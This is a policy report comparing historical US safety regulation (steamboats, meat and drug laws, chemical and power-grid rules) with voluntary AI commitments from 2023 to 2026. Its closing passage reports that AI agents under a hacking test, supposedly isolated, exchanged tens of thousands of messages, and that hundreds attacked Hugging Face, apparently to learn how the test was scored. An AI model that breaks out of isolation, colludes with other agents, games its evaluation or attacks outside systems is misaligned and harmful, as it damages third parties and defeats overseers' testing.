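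The largest packers at first opposed stricter inspection because of its cost. As customers lost trust in their meat, the packers came to see inspection as a way to regain that trust. They supported the Meat Inspection Act of 1906 on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspectors. The act greatly expanded federal inspection of slaughtering, packing and canning, and smaller packers found its standards harder to meet.

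Capture theory explains the terms of this law better than its timing. The packers had wanted government certification since at least 1891, but they accepted the broader system only after the scandal made it valuable to them. Law and Libecap call the 1906 act the direct result of Sinclair's work. That is a fair account of why Congress acted then, but Congress was expanding an existing inspection system for an industry that had already profited from it. An industry with no use for certification might have resisted regulation more strongly after a similar exposé.

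### The Pure Food and Drugs Act

Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in the same year, after considering bills since 1890. Producers watered milk, mixed cottonseed oil into lard and added preservatives without listing them on the label. Shoppers could not detect most of this. Scientists disagreed about how much of it was dangerous, but they had good evidence that it was common. Patent medicines often contained alcohol or opiates, and were sold directly to the public with few limits on what sellers could claim.

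Deep divisions within the food industry stopped bills from passing. Corn and hog producers supported an 1890 bill against adulterated food because lard mixed with cottonseed oil was taking their customers. A weaker version passed the Senate in 1892, but cottonseed producers had it blocked in the House. Makers of cream of tartar baking powder wanted wording that would hurt their cheaper rivals, who used alum. By 1900, one side or the other would oppose any wording. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted labels to expose blended whiskey, and blenders fought bills that would have made them reveal their recipes.

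In Kennard's model, a firm that gains from regulation becomes an ally of the policymaker who wants it. Such alliances failed in the fights over food legislation because each producer supported one draft and opposed the next, and sponsors could not find wording that enough producers would support at once. A divided industry helps a bill more when firms disagree about whether to have a rule than when each firm wants a rule that targets others.

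Nearly every state had passed its own food law by 1900, so large manufacturers and wholesalers wanted a single federal one. A Chicago wholesaler told Congress that he needed a lawyer for each state. These firms also hoped that a federal law would override stricter state rules. Some state regulators opposed a federal law because they feared it would make them redundant.

Harvey Wiley did the most to build the reform coalition. He was chief of the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). His bureau had been publishing studies of adulterated food since 1887. He fed preservatives to volunteers on the department's staff, known as the "poison squad", and spoke at women's clubs. The American Medical Association (AMA) also wanted controls on patent medicines, which endangered patients and competed with doctors. Makers of the medicines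 opposed the controls, as did newspapers that relied on their advertising.

In autumn 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams published a series on patent medicines in *Collier's* magazine. Wiley helped him gather material, and the AMA reprinted the articles for doctors. Women's groups sent large numbers of petitions to Congress.

Law and Libecap tested whether this publicity broke the deadlock by comparing two Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to consider a very similar bill and one in February 1906 on the bill that became law. The table shows how the probability of a yes vote changed with features of a senator's state, holding party, ideology and other features constant. The last row uses members' payments to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned for the law, as a measure of organised reformers.

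| | 1903 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|
| Senators voting yes | 32% | 71% |
| State makes straight whiskey | +42 points | +39 points |
| $1 more patent medicine produced per resident | −14 points | −4 points, could be chance |
| Temperance dues one standard deviation higher | +5 points, could be chance | +15 points |

Law and Libecap read this as evidence for several theories. Straight whiskey producers, who expected to gain at their rivals' expense, mattered in both votes. After the articles, opposition from patent medicine makers faded and reformers became influential. The articles had made it politically damaging for senators to defend the industry. They also explain the February vote better than *The Jungle*, which did not appear as a book until that year.

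The table makes the test look more decisive than it is. If the votes are treated as independent, Law and Libecap's margins of error are too wide to rule out chance for either of the two most important changes, those for medicine makers and reformers. The whiskey result depends on four states with eight senators in total. The votes were also on different questions, since a senator might refuse to take up a bill in 1903 without being ready to vote against it. And President Theodore Roosevelt pressed his party to support the law in 1906, which could have changed votes even without the articles in *Collier's*.

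The act disappointed nearly everyone who had fought for it. Wiley's enforcement favoured straight whiskey, but he resigned after a few years and his successors did not continue the practice. A 1912 amendment required officials to prove fraud to convict a company for false medical claims, so the patent medicines that had caused the outcry largely escaped regulation. Producers had helped to write the law but did not gain lasting control of the agency, which is a problem for the simpler forms of capture theory. Law and Libecap think the Bureau of Chemistry may have been the only lasting winner.

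### The 1938 act and the elixir deaths

By the 1930s reformers and officials saw many gaps in the law. The FDA wanted control over cosmetics, medical devices and advertising, and a ban on false claims for drugs, according to FDA's *Part II*. Congress began hearings on a new bill in 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballent, 1981) reports that by 1937 the parties had settled most of their disagreements but Congress had stalled.

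In autumn 1937 the Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous solvent, diethylene glycol. The law required no safety test before sale. The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports. The AMA identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. Nearly all of the FDA's field staff searched for the remaining bottles and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons.

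The usual story is that the deaths caused the law. Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) treats this as one example of a general "tragedy" account, in which a disaster angers the public and elected officials respond with a statute. This account rivals capture theory because the pressure comes from the public, not the industry.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives officials a much larger part. A former FDA employee summarises Carpenter's argument in a review of his later book for the magazine Asterisk. The FDA had already been pushing for power to approve drugs. The deaths received limited news coverage, partly because most of the victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Sympathy grew after a report by the FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which the FDA was then part of, drew attention to the death of a young white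 girl. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the report included a letter and photograph from the Nidiffer case and presented the deaths as avoidable under a better law. Legislators used the report to redraft the stalled bill, and after some bargaining, President Franklin Roosevelt signed it in June 1938.

The new act required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, which went well beyond correcting labels. Officials had a solution ready when legislators were looking for one, and their quick recall of the elixir had also given Congress a reason to trust them with more power.

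Still, the dates are partly consistent with the simpler explanation. On 16 November 1937, about five weeks after the AMA's first reports, the Senate asked for a full account of the deaths. It was therefore already concerned when it received the report, and the officials who wrote it probably influenced what the law contained more than whether Congress paid attention. None of this suggests that divisions within the industry mattered much, and the review credits the FDA and its allies in Congress and women's groups with the result.

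Carpenter's evidence is stronger for the next major drug law. In 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to make companies prove that their drugs worked was failing in Congress. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had declined to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. Kefauver's subcommittee leaked her story to the *Washington Post*, which published it in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and Congress passed the law by October. The officials and their allies not only reacted to a focusing event but also chose when the public would hear about it.

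### What the cases share

| Law | Focusing event | Divided industry | Bill already drafted | Official with a reputation to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | *Moselle* explosion | Little sign of it | Yes, passed by the Senate | No obvious one |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Series of wrecks | Little sign of it | An earlier law to amend | No obvious one |
| Meat, 1906 | *The Jungle* | Yes, over shipped beef | An earlier law to expand | Less important than the book |
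| Food and drugs, 1906 | Patent medicine articles, then *The Jungle* | Yes, and it blocked earlier bills | Yes, since 1890 | Harvey Wiley |
| Drugs, 1938 | Elixir deaths | Not decisive | Yes, stalled since 1933 | FDA leaders |

Every row has a focusing event and a draft or earlier law to build on, but not every row has a divided industry. The failures also fit this pattern. Food bills failed for fifteen years without a scandal, and reformers had no agreed bill to push when the explosions of 1824 and 1830 happened. Still, five successful laws are a small, selected sample, and the pattern might weaken considerably if a search of the record found disasters that led to no law even though a bill was ready.

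An official with a strong reputation seems to matter most for what a law contains. Congress had no such official in 1838 and wrote a vague law. Wiley and the later FDA leaders had spent years collecting evidence, and each obtained new powers for an agency. But the detailed act of 1852 shows that Congress could write a strong law without such an official if it had an earlier failure to learn from.

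### How well the comparison with AI works

These cases seem to support detailed AI rules and an expert national regulator. The vague steamboat law of 1838 did little, a later, detailed law did more, and in 1871 Congress created a single national inspection service that could make safety rules. On this view, California's vetoed SB 1047 risked failing as the 1838 law had, because it left technical details to a state agency and a new Board of Frontier Models.

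That comparison is weak. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 worked separately, without a common standard or much supervision. A central board that sets guidance is closer to the 1852 system, which had the "rulemaking capacities" of later safety regulators, according to a scholar quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. Leaving details until later need not weaken a law if the people who fill them in have expertise and authority.

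The state disclosure laws that came after SB 1047 are a closer match for the 1906 act than SB 1047 is, because they too let a company sell a product that nobody has found to be safe. SB 1047 selected models by training compute and cost rather than by what they could do, much as the 1906 act checked a medicine's label rather than whether the medicine worked. But SB 1047's thresholds only decided which developers had duties. A licensing rule would be the equivalent of the 1938 act. American drug law moved from the 1906 act to the 1938 act after 32 years and more than 100 deaths, and AI law may not follow the same path.

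The history also includes rules that were too strict. In 1865 Britain limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a person with a red flag to walk ahead. Railway and carriage businesses had lobbied for limits on the new competitor. Parliament kept the rule for three decades, and by then engineers had built much lighter and safer vehicles. Ball similarly fears that industries threatened by AI would use safety law to slow it down.

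AI differs most from these cases in the evidence of harm. Boilers exploded every year, and the Franklin Institute's researchers could blow up test boilers in a quarry to learn why. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so supporters of a law must persuade legislators with near misses and tests. Kelsey's story shows that a near miss can be enough, but Americans could see the harm thalidomide had done abroad, while the Hugging Face attack doesn't show them what the worst outcome would look like.

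Companies' desire for uniform rules may also have a different effect now. In 1906, national food companies could escape conflicting state laws by supporting a federal law that imposed its own duties, and their desire for uniformity helped it pass. AI developers also complain about conflicting state laws, but a moratorium on those laws, like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, would address their complaint without imposing any federal duties. If Congress considers such a moratorium again, the desire for uniformity could help prevent a binding rule.

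## Historical cases: chemicals and electricity

Steamboat owners, meat packers and medicine makers had few safety rules of their own when Congress began to regulate them. Chemical companies and electric utilities wrote voluntary rules first and worked under them for years, as frontier developers now do. Their history is therefore more relevant to the question of when voluntary rules become law.

### Responsible Care

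In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Eight months later a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so an accident caused by one company's carelessness also hurt companies that had been careful.

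The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. It took effect in the United States in October 1989, and every member had to adopt it. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, and no outside body had to check the grades. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short of the codes.

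King and Lenox tested whether the programme made its members cleaner. After Bhopal, Congress had passed a law requiring factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

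They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in its branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, with larger plants counting for more.

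In 1990 members polluted more than this benchmark would predict, and over the next six years they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside the programme.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, the programme's effect was small enough to be due to chance. That test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look more polluting.

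King and Lenox conclude that, without penalties, a poor performer could use membership as cover. The members' slow improvement is better evidence for this than their heavy pollution at the start, because most of the 1990 members probably belonged to the association before it adopted the programme, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join afterwards.

It is harder to say whether Responsible Care held off stricter rules. It did not prevent a law on accidents, the problem that had prompted the program. Section 112(r), which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990, requires plants that handle dangerous chemicals to plan for accidents. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) discusses this section alongside Responsible Care, which already required members to write such plans.

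Responsible Care may more plausibly have forestalled an overhaul of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, because Congress left the act's main provisions unchanged for 40 years. But the first bill to overhaul it came only in 2005, and the industry lobbied against that bill. Responsible Care may have reduced demand for a new law, or demand may already have been low. A comparison with industries that had no such programme would not settle the question, because Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusted, which is also where laws were most likely.

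The programme did become stricter without a law. By 2002 the industry had replaced the original codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that partly credits his research with Lenox for improving the programme. He argues that such programmes work when outsiders check compliance and when campaigners or the threat of regulation push members to comply.

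### Why the chemical industry accepted a stronger law

The Toxic Substances Control Act was binding, but it left most safety decisions to companies. A manufacturer could start making a new chemical if the EPA did not object within 90 to 180 days. To restrict a chemical already on sale, the agency had to weigh the cost, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned its asbestos ban partly because of this requirement. Perkins Coie's *Implications of New Lautenberg Act's Sweeping Changes* counts five chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA had banned since 1976, including asbestos.

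The industry defended this system for decades. In 2006 its trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, told a Senate hearing that the act was "a sound statutory and regulatory system". *Should we continue to take the chemical industry at its word* (Denison, 2010) contrasts this statement with the ten principles for "modernizing" the act that the council published in 2009.

The council's president, Dooley (2011), later gave its reasons in *It's Time to Modernize TSCA*, blaming a lack of confidence in federal regulation for lawsuits, state and local bans, and retailers and consumers abandoning products. Pressure from states was growing. In January 2011, legislators in more than 30 states introduced chemical safety bills or announced plans to do so, according to testimony to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2010) also points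 to the European Union's new chemicals rules. Logomasini (2012), a critic who thought the reform unnecessary, says in *The Real Meaning of TSCA Modernization* that industry lobbyists mainly wanted a federal law that would override the state ones.

Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), doubted at first that the industry wanted a law. In 2010 House staff held ten two-hour meetings on a draft bill. By his account, the industry attended all of them, complained about every proposal and offered none of its own. It also fought an amendment that would have let the EPA order tests of oil spill dispersants without a long rulemaking, although the council had called for that kind of power in its principles.

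Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat who had sought reform for years, and David Vitter, a Republican ally of the industry, introduced the first bill with support from both parties in May 2013. Lautenberg died less than two weeks later. *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal* (Denison, 2016) describes three years of negotiation in which other senators backed the bill in exchange for making it stronger. The final version passed the House by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by voice vote, and President Obama signed it in June 2016.

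### What each side traded

Companies accepted that the EPA would review chemicals already in use and would have to make a safety finding on each new one before anyone could sell it. The agency would judge whether a chemical was dangerous without considering cost, and courts could enforce its deadlines. Companies would also pay about $25 million a year towards the programme.

In return, federal decisions would override many state restrictions. The table lists the main terms, which Senator Barbara Boxer described in debate (Congressional Record, *TSCA Modernization Act of 2015*, 2016).

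| Situation | What a state can do |
|---|---|
| The EPA has not selected the chemical for review | Restrict it freely |
| The EPA has just selected it | Act within about 18 months, and keep the restriction until the EPA's final decision |
| The EPA's review is under way | Nothing new without a waiver, unless the chemical is one of the first ten reviewed or a company asked for the review |
| The EPA has issued its final rule | Nothing different without a waiver |
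| The state's restriction dates from before 22 April 2016 | Keep it |

The "pause", a ban on new state restrictions while the EPA reviewed a chemical, was especially contentious because it could stop a state from acting before any federal protection existed. In *TSCA Implementation*, an advocate's analysis, Belliveau (2016) calculated that the pause could last up to three and a half years and that the EPA could take more than 13 years to phase out an unsafe chemical. The Washington Department of Ecology (2016) asked Congress to remove or reform the pause. However, the EPA did have to reach a decision at the end of the pause.

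Boxer said she would have preferred floor preemption. Senator Edward Markey said he and others accepted limits on their states only as they won a stronger federal programme.

The bargain split the reform coalition. EDF supported it. Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families, an alliance of 450 health, environmental, labour and business groups, had led the campaign for reform. It said in *Final chemical reform bill headed for votes this week* that the bill had improved greatly but still fell short of what most health and environmental organisations could endorse. The Center for Environmental Health withheld its support because of the pause. According to Green Newton (2016), the Alliance for a Healthy Tomorrow thanked the negotiators for protecting older state laws but also declined to back the bill. The Environmental Working Group (2016) was the harshest critic, saying that the bill put chemical companies'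 interests above the public's.

These refusals seem to have strengthened the law. Boxer told the Senate that without the 450 groups she could not have negotiated important improvements. The groups willing to compromise helped keep talks going, while the others gave her a reason to ask for more. This worked because the industry wanted a bill too. If the companies had been happy with the old law, they could have left the talks when faced with the same demands.

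Toxic-Free Future, a reform group, still objects to the law's limits on states in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, updated in March 2026. But the group finds that states can continue to take the lead on many chemicals, and perhaps most.

### Mandatory standards for the power grid

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Utilities already had voluntary guides to reliable operation. According to the chronology of NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, a reliability bill followed in 1967. Congress did not pass it, and the utilities founded NERC in 1968. They seem to have done so to forestall legislation, although the order of events does not show that the bill would otherwise have passed.

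The voluntary system stayed in place after another major blackout, in the western states in 1996. Western utilities responded the next year with their own compliance programme, according to the timeline in Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*.

Early in 2003 NERC's president, Michael Gent, told Congress that its rules "are not now enforceable", as Electricity Forum's *North American Electric Reliability Council Warned of Potential Blackout* reports. On 14 August that year, the largest blackout in North American history left up to 50 million people without power across eight states and Ontario. Soon afterwards a spokesman for the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, said that it supported mandatory rules, though it still favoured deregulation.

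The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the causes of the 2003 blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). In the covering letter to its report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), the task force told the two countries' leaders that the first priority was to make compliance with reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for violations.

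Congress made that change in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. The act has an industry body write the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decide whether to approve them. FERC gave NERC the job in 2006 and approved the first mandatory standards in March 2007, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. A utility that breaks them can be fined up to $1 million a day. FERC cannot write the standards itself, according to training material from EZ-pdh. The law extends FERC's authority to city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, which are otherwise exempt from most of its economic regulation.

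Utilities had a practical reason to want this. One company's mistake can black out its neighbours, so even careful utilities were at risk while others could ignore the rules. When the standards became mandatory in 2007, NERC's chief, Rick Sergel, said that voluntary guidelines had worked well "to a point" but that the industry was "no stronger than its weakest link" (ElectricNet, 2007). The law also added little cost for utilities that already followed NERC's guidelines.

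### How opponents become supporters

Chemical companies spent years defending a weak law and then helped to replace it. Political scientists Vormedal and Meckling have a theory of how firms shift like this over several rounds of policymaking. They distinguish a company's interests, which are mostly about profit, from the position it takes in public. Support for a rule is sincere if the rule suits the company's interests, and strategic if the company would rather have no rule but thinks open opposition would fail or hurt it too much. Sincere support should last longer, since a strategic supporter can change sides once the pressure eases.

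They identify three sets of drivers:

| Driver | What changes for the firm | Likely support |
|---|---|---|
| Political | A regulatory threat, an activist campaign or rivals' defection makes opposition costly | Strategic |
| Policy | An existing rule gives it an advantage, teaches it what compliance costs, or leaves it with different rules in different markets | Sincere |
| Market | New technology or competition makes the rule profitable | Sincere |

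Vormedal and Meckling apply the theory to American power companies, oil and gas producers and carmakers from the mid-1990s to 2020. In the 1990s nearly all of them opposed climate policy. By 2009 Congress was considering cap and trade, several states were setting up their own schemes, and the EPA had said it would regulate emissions if Congress did not. Duke Energy, which got nearly 70% of its power from coal, supported a bill, but only with generous free permits. Vormedal and Meckling class that support as strategic. They class Exelon's as sincere, because over 90% of its power was nuclear and it expected to gain the equivalent of 36% of its operating income.

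Cheap gas and renewable power then changed what some companies wanted. Dominion cut coal from 47.5% of its generation in 2006 to 15% in 2017, and supported the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limit on power-station emissions, in court. American Electric Power had backed cap and trade, but it still relied on coal for 70% of its generation and opposed the plan.

The carmakers fit the pattern less well. General Motors (GM) had some of the least efficient cars in the industry, so Vormedal and Meckling treat its support for President Trump's weaker fuel standards as sincere. Yet GM changed sides shortly after Trump lost the 2020 election, and a sincere position should have outlasted his defeat. Vormedal and Meckling infer a company's interests from what it owns and makes, which may be too crude a method to distinguish sincere support from strategic support.

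Vormedal and Meckling's theory explains the start of the chemical industry's shift well. State laws and consumer campaigns made reform harder to oppose, and the industry then endorsed reform in general while fighting particular proposals, as a strategic supporter would. The industry's aims by 2016 are less clear. Vormedal and Meckling count conflicting state rules as a political threat in the climate case, but their "policy driver" category also includes firms that want one standard across many markets. Chemical companies could have sincerely wanted uniform rules and accepted a stronger EPA to get them.

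How the companies act when the pressure eases would be a better guide to their motives. Congress began hearings on the 2016 law in January 2025, and the Environmental Defense Fund warns in *How our bedrock chemical safety law, the Lautenberg Act, protects us* that a rewrite could remove the law's main health protections. If the companies press to weaken the EPA's powers while keeping the limits on states, their support for those powers was probably strategic.

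The theory explains the electricity case less well. Utilities had been exposed to one another's mistakes for as long as their networks had been connected, so that exposure cannot explain why support for mandatory rules grew when it did. Deregulation may have mattered, because competing companies have less reason to help each other without compensation. That would count as a market driver, but this is a guess. The 2003 blackout added political pressure, but Gent had already told Congress that the rules needed to be enforceable.

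### Which voluntary regimes hardened

In both industries, companies accepted a stronger law when it gave them something that voluntary commitments could not. Chemical companies needed Congress to override state laws, and utilities needed penalties to make neighbouring utilities follow the rules. The members of Responsible Care had less to gain from turning their codes into law. They already polluted more than their competitors, so enforceable limits on emissions could have hurt them more.

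AI developers, who also want uniform rules, resemble the chemical companies more than the utilities. One developer's accident may damage the others' reputations and provoke regulation, but it doesn't shut down their servers.

The chemicals law also differs from the boiler, food and drug cases in that no single disaster prompted the reform as a whole. A 2014 spill that contaminated drinking water in West Virginia led to one provision, on chemicals stored near water supplies. A long bargain between reformers and an industry with its own reasons to want a law seems to have been enough for the rest. The blackouts of 1965 and 1996 did not lead to mandatory standards for the grid, but the 2003 blackout did, at a time when NERC was already asking for them and Congress was debating a bill.

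Divisions within the industry played little visible part in either law. In 2010 SOCMA, an association of chemical manufacturers, attacked the House bill more fiercely than the American Chemistry Council did, but both objected to it. Divisions among the reformers affected the 2016 law more than divisions within the industry did.

This evidence comes from only two American laws, one of which replaced a weak statute rather than a voluntary regime, and many explanations could fit two cases. The three blackouts make a better comparison, because the industry was the same each time and only the last, in 2003, led to a binding rule. But that blackout was also the largest, and it came after deregulation had begun, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether Congress acted because the industry was ready or because 50 million people had lost power.

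## Voluntary AI commitments from 2023 to 2026

American utilities worked under voluntary reliability rules for 37 years before Congress made them mandatory. AI developers made their first joint promises to the White House in July 2023, and by the end of 2026 three states had written some of the same practices into law. The federal government still relied mainly on pledges, although by then AI models had broken into the systems of several outside organisations.

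### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have internal and external testers probe their models for dangers, to share safety information with governments and one another, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on each model's capabilities and limits, research on social risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

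At first the commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they placed no obligation on a company that never surpassed those models. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

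A licensing system of the kind OpenAI was then calling for would probably have needed an act of Congress, but President Biden could order companies to hand over information, and he did so three months after the first pledges. His executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers of sufficiently capable models share safety test results before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). So the pledges did not prevent a binding rule on one of the subjects they covered. President Trump repealed the order on his first day in office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, so they formally remained in place after the repeal.

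The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next major AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. It also agreed to define how much risk was too much, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. CSIS places these commitments among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it compares, and thinks they probably emerged from negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The governments at Seoul could not legislate together, so a binding version would have required each of them to pass its own law. The European Union was completing its AI Act at the time.

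Many companies met the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. Companies had a reason to publish because a missing document is easy to notice. The expensive part of the promise, stopping work, applies only if a model becomes too dangerous, so nobody could yet observe whether companies would keep it.

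### Scoring the White House signatories

Wang and colleagues tested how well 16 companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence from before the end of 2024. They accepted only material that the company itself had released, not leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

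Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The 16 companies together earned 8 of a possible 48 points on the three indicators for this commitment, and 11 of them earned none.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ greatly from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Some of the companies also developed few models of their own, so they had little to protect. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise in private.

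A high score is ambiguous too, because a company may have followed the practice before it signed, or might have adopted it without signing. Unlike King and Lenox's work on Responsible Care, the study has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether signing changed companies' behaviour. It does show that the White House set up no way to check this. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

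### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the most demanding promises of any developer when it committed, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

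This is the free-riding problem again. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and investors, while the danger from its rivals' models remains. A year earlier, Wildeford had warned that competition could push companies to abandon their safety commitments. He also gave the example of Google, which said in 2018, after protests by its staff, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

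Anthropic could reasonably say that a pause by one company would do little good. That is also an argument for a law that makes every developer pause under the same conditions. A disclosure statute such as California's SB 53 would not require this, because it lets developers weaken their own frameworks.

### From government clearance to a voluntary scheme

Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the company gave it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences first. Mythos alarmed an administration that had until then opposed most AI regulation, even though nobody had used the model to cause a disaster.

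In early May the White House was considering a rule that would require developers to get government clearance before releasing certain models, according to The National Law Review. White House adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

Officials dropped the idea of mandatory requirements within weeks. The order that Trump planned to sign on 21 May would have set up a voluntary system giving the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its public release. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Even so, Trump cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand.

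Reports differ on who persuaded Trump to cancel the order. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, called him that morning. Sacks feared that a later government could make the voluntary review mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called before the cancellation. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied this and said the conversations took place afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

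Companies disagreed about the terms of the draft's voluntary scheme. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. National security officials had sought the longer period. None of these accounts describes a company asking for mandatory clearance, so the policymakers who briefly favoured it had no visible ally in the industry.

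Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) calls it considerably weaker than the original because the maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical.

The difference may be smaller than it appears from the numbers. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the 30 days end on the date a developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners". The public may get it much later, as with Mythos. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance.

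In May, Sacks used companies' voluntary caution as an argument against making caution compulsory, a clear example of the reasoning behind forestalling. He said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. It is hard to know how much this argument mattered, since Trump and Sacks also objected to regulation on other grounds.

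The administration was still willing to use some compulsion. Ten days after signing the order, it used export controls to cut off foreign users of Mythos and Fable. It seems to have objected mainly to a permanent system requiring every developer of a powerful model to get permission.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

According to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), the administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished in September.

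That month 28 organisations asked Trump to release the White House AI framework. They ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that officials may need to keep some parts secret, but warn that sharing the framework only with the largest developers could put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and lead to regulatory capture.

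Secrecy also weakens the pressure on a company to keep its commitments. Customers and journalists can't object to a broken promise they haven't seen. Consumer-protection law does little to help, because a company can hardly mislead the public with a commitment it made in private.

### The Hugging Face attack and the September accord

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

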